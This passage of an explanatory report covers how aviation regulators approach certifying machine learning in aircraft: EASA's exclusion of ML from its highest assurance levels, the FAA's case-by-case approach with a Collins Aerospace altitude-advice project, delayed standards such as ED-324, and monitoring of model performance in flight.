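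Aviation regulators are more restrictive. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first exclude machine learning from components at its two highest assurance levels, A and B. Level B normally corresponds to a "hazardous" failure, which is how Airbus classified an uncontrollable nose-down command on the A330. A learned version of that aircraft's stall protection would therefore probably not qualify. EASA also wants applicants to set a numerical limit on how much worse a model could perform on new data than on its training data. Such limits usually assume that both sets of data come from the same source.

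The FAA works case by case and starts with models that do not change once in service. One early project, from Collins Aerospace, uses a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow each recommendation, so a bad one does little harm. The project therefore provides experience of approving a neural network but little evidence about one that acts automatically.

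Most of the aviation rules are still drafts. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June, EASA (2026) opened a consultation on guidance that for the first time covers advanced automation, in which a human may not be present. The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

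EASA's guidance on in-flight monitoring covers a model's inputs, outputs and internal picture of the situation. EASA (2026) advises other regulators to ask how an operator will detect changes in the data and a decline in performance after approval.
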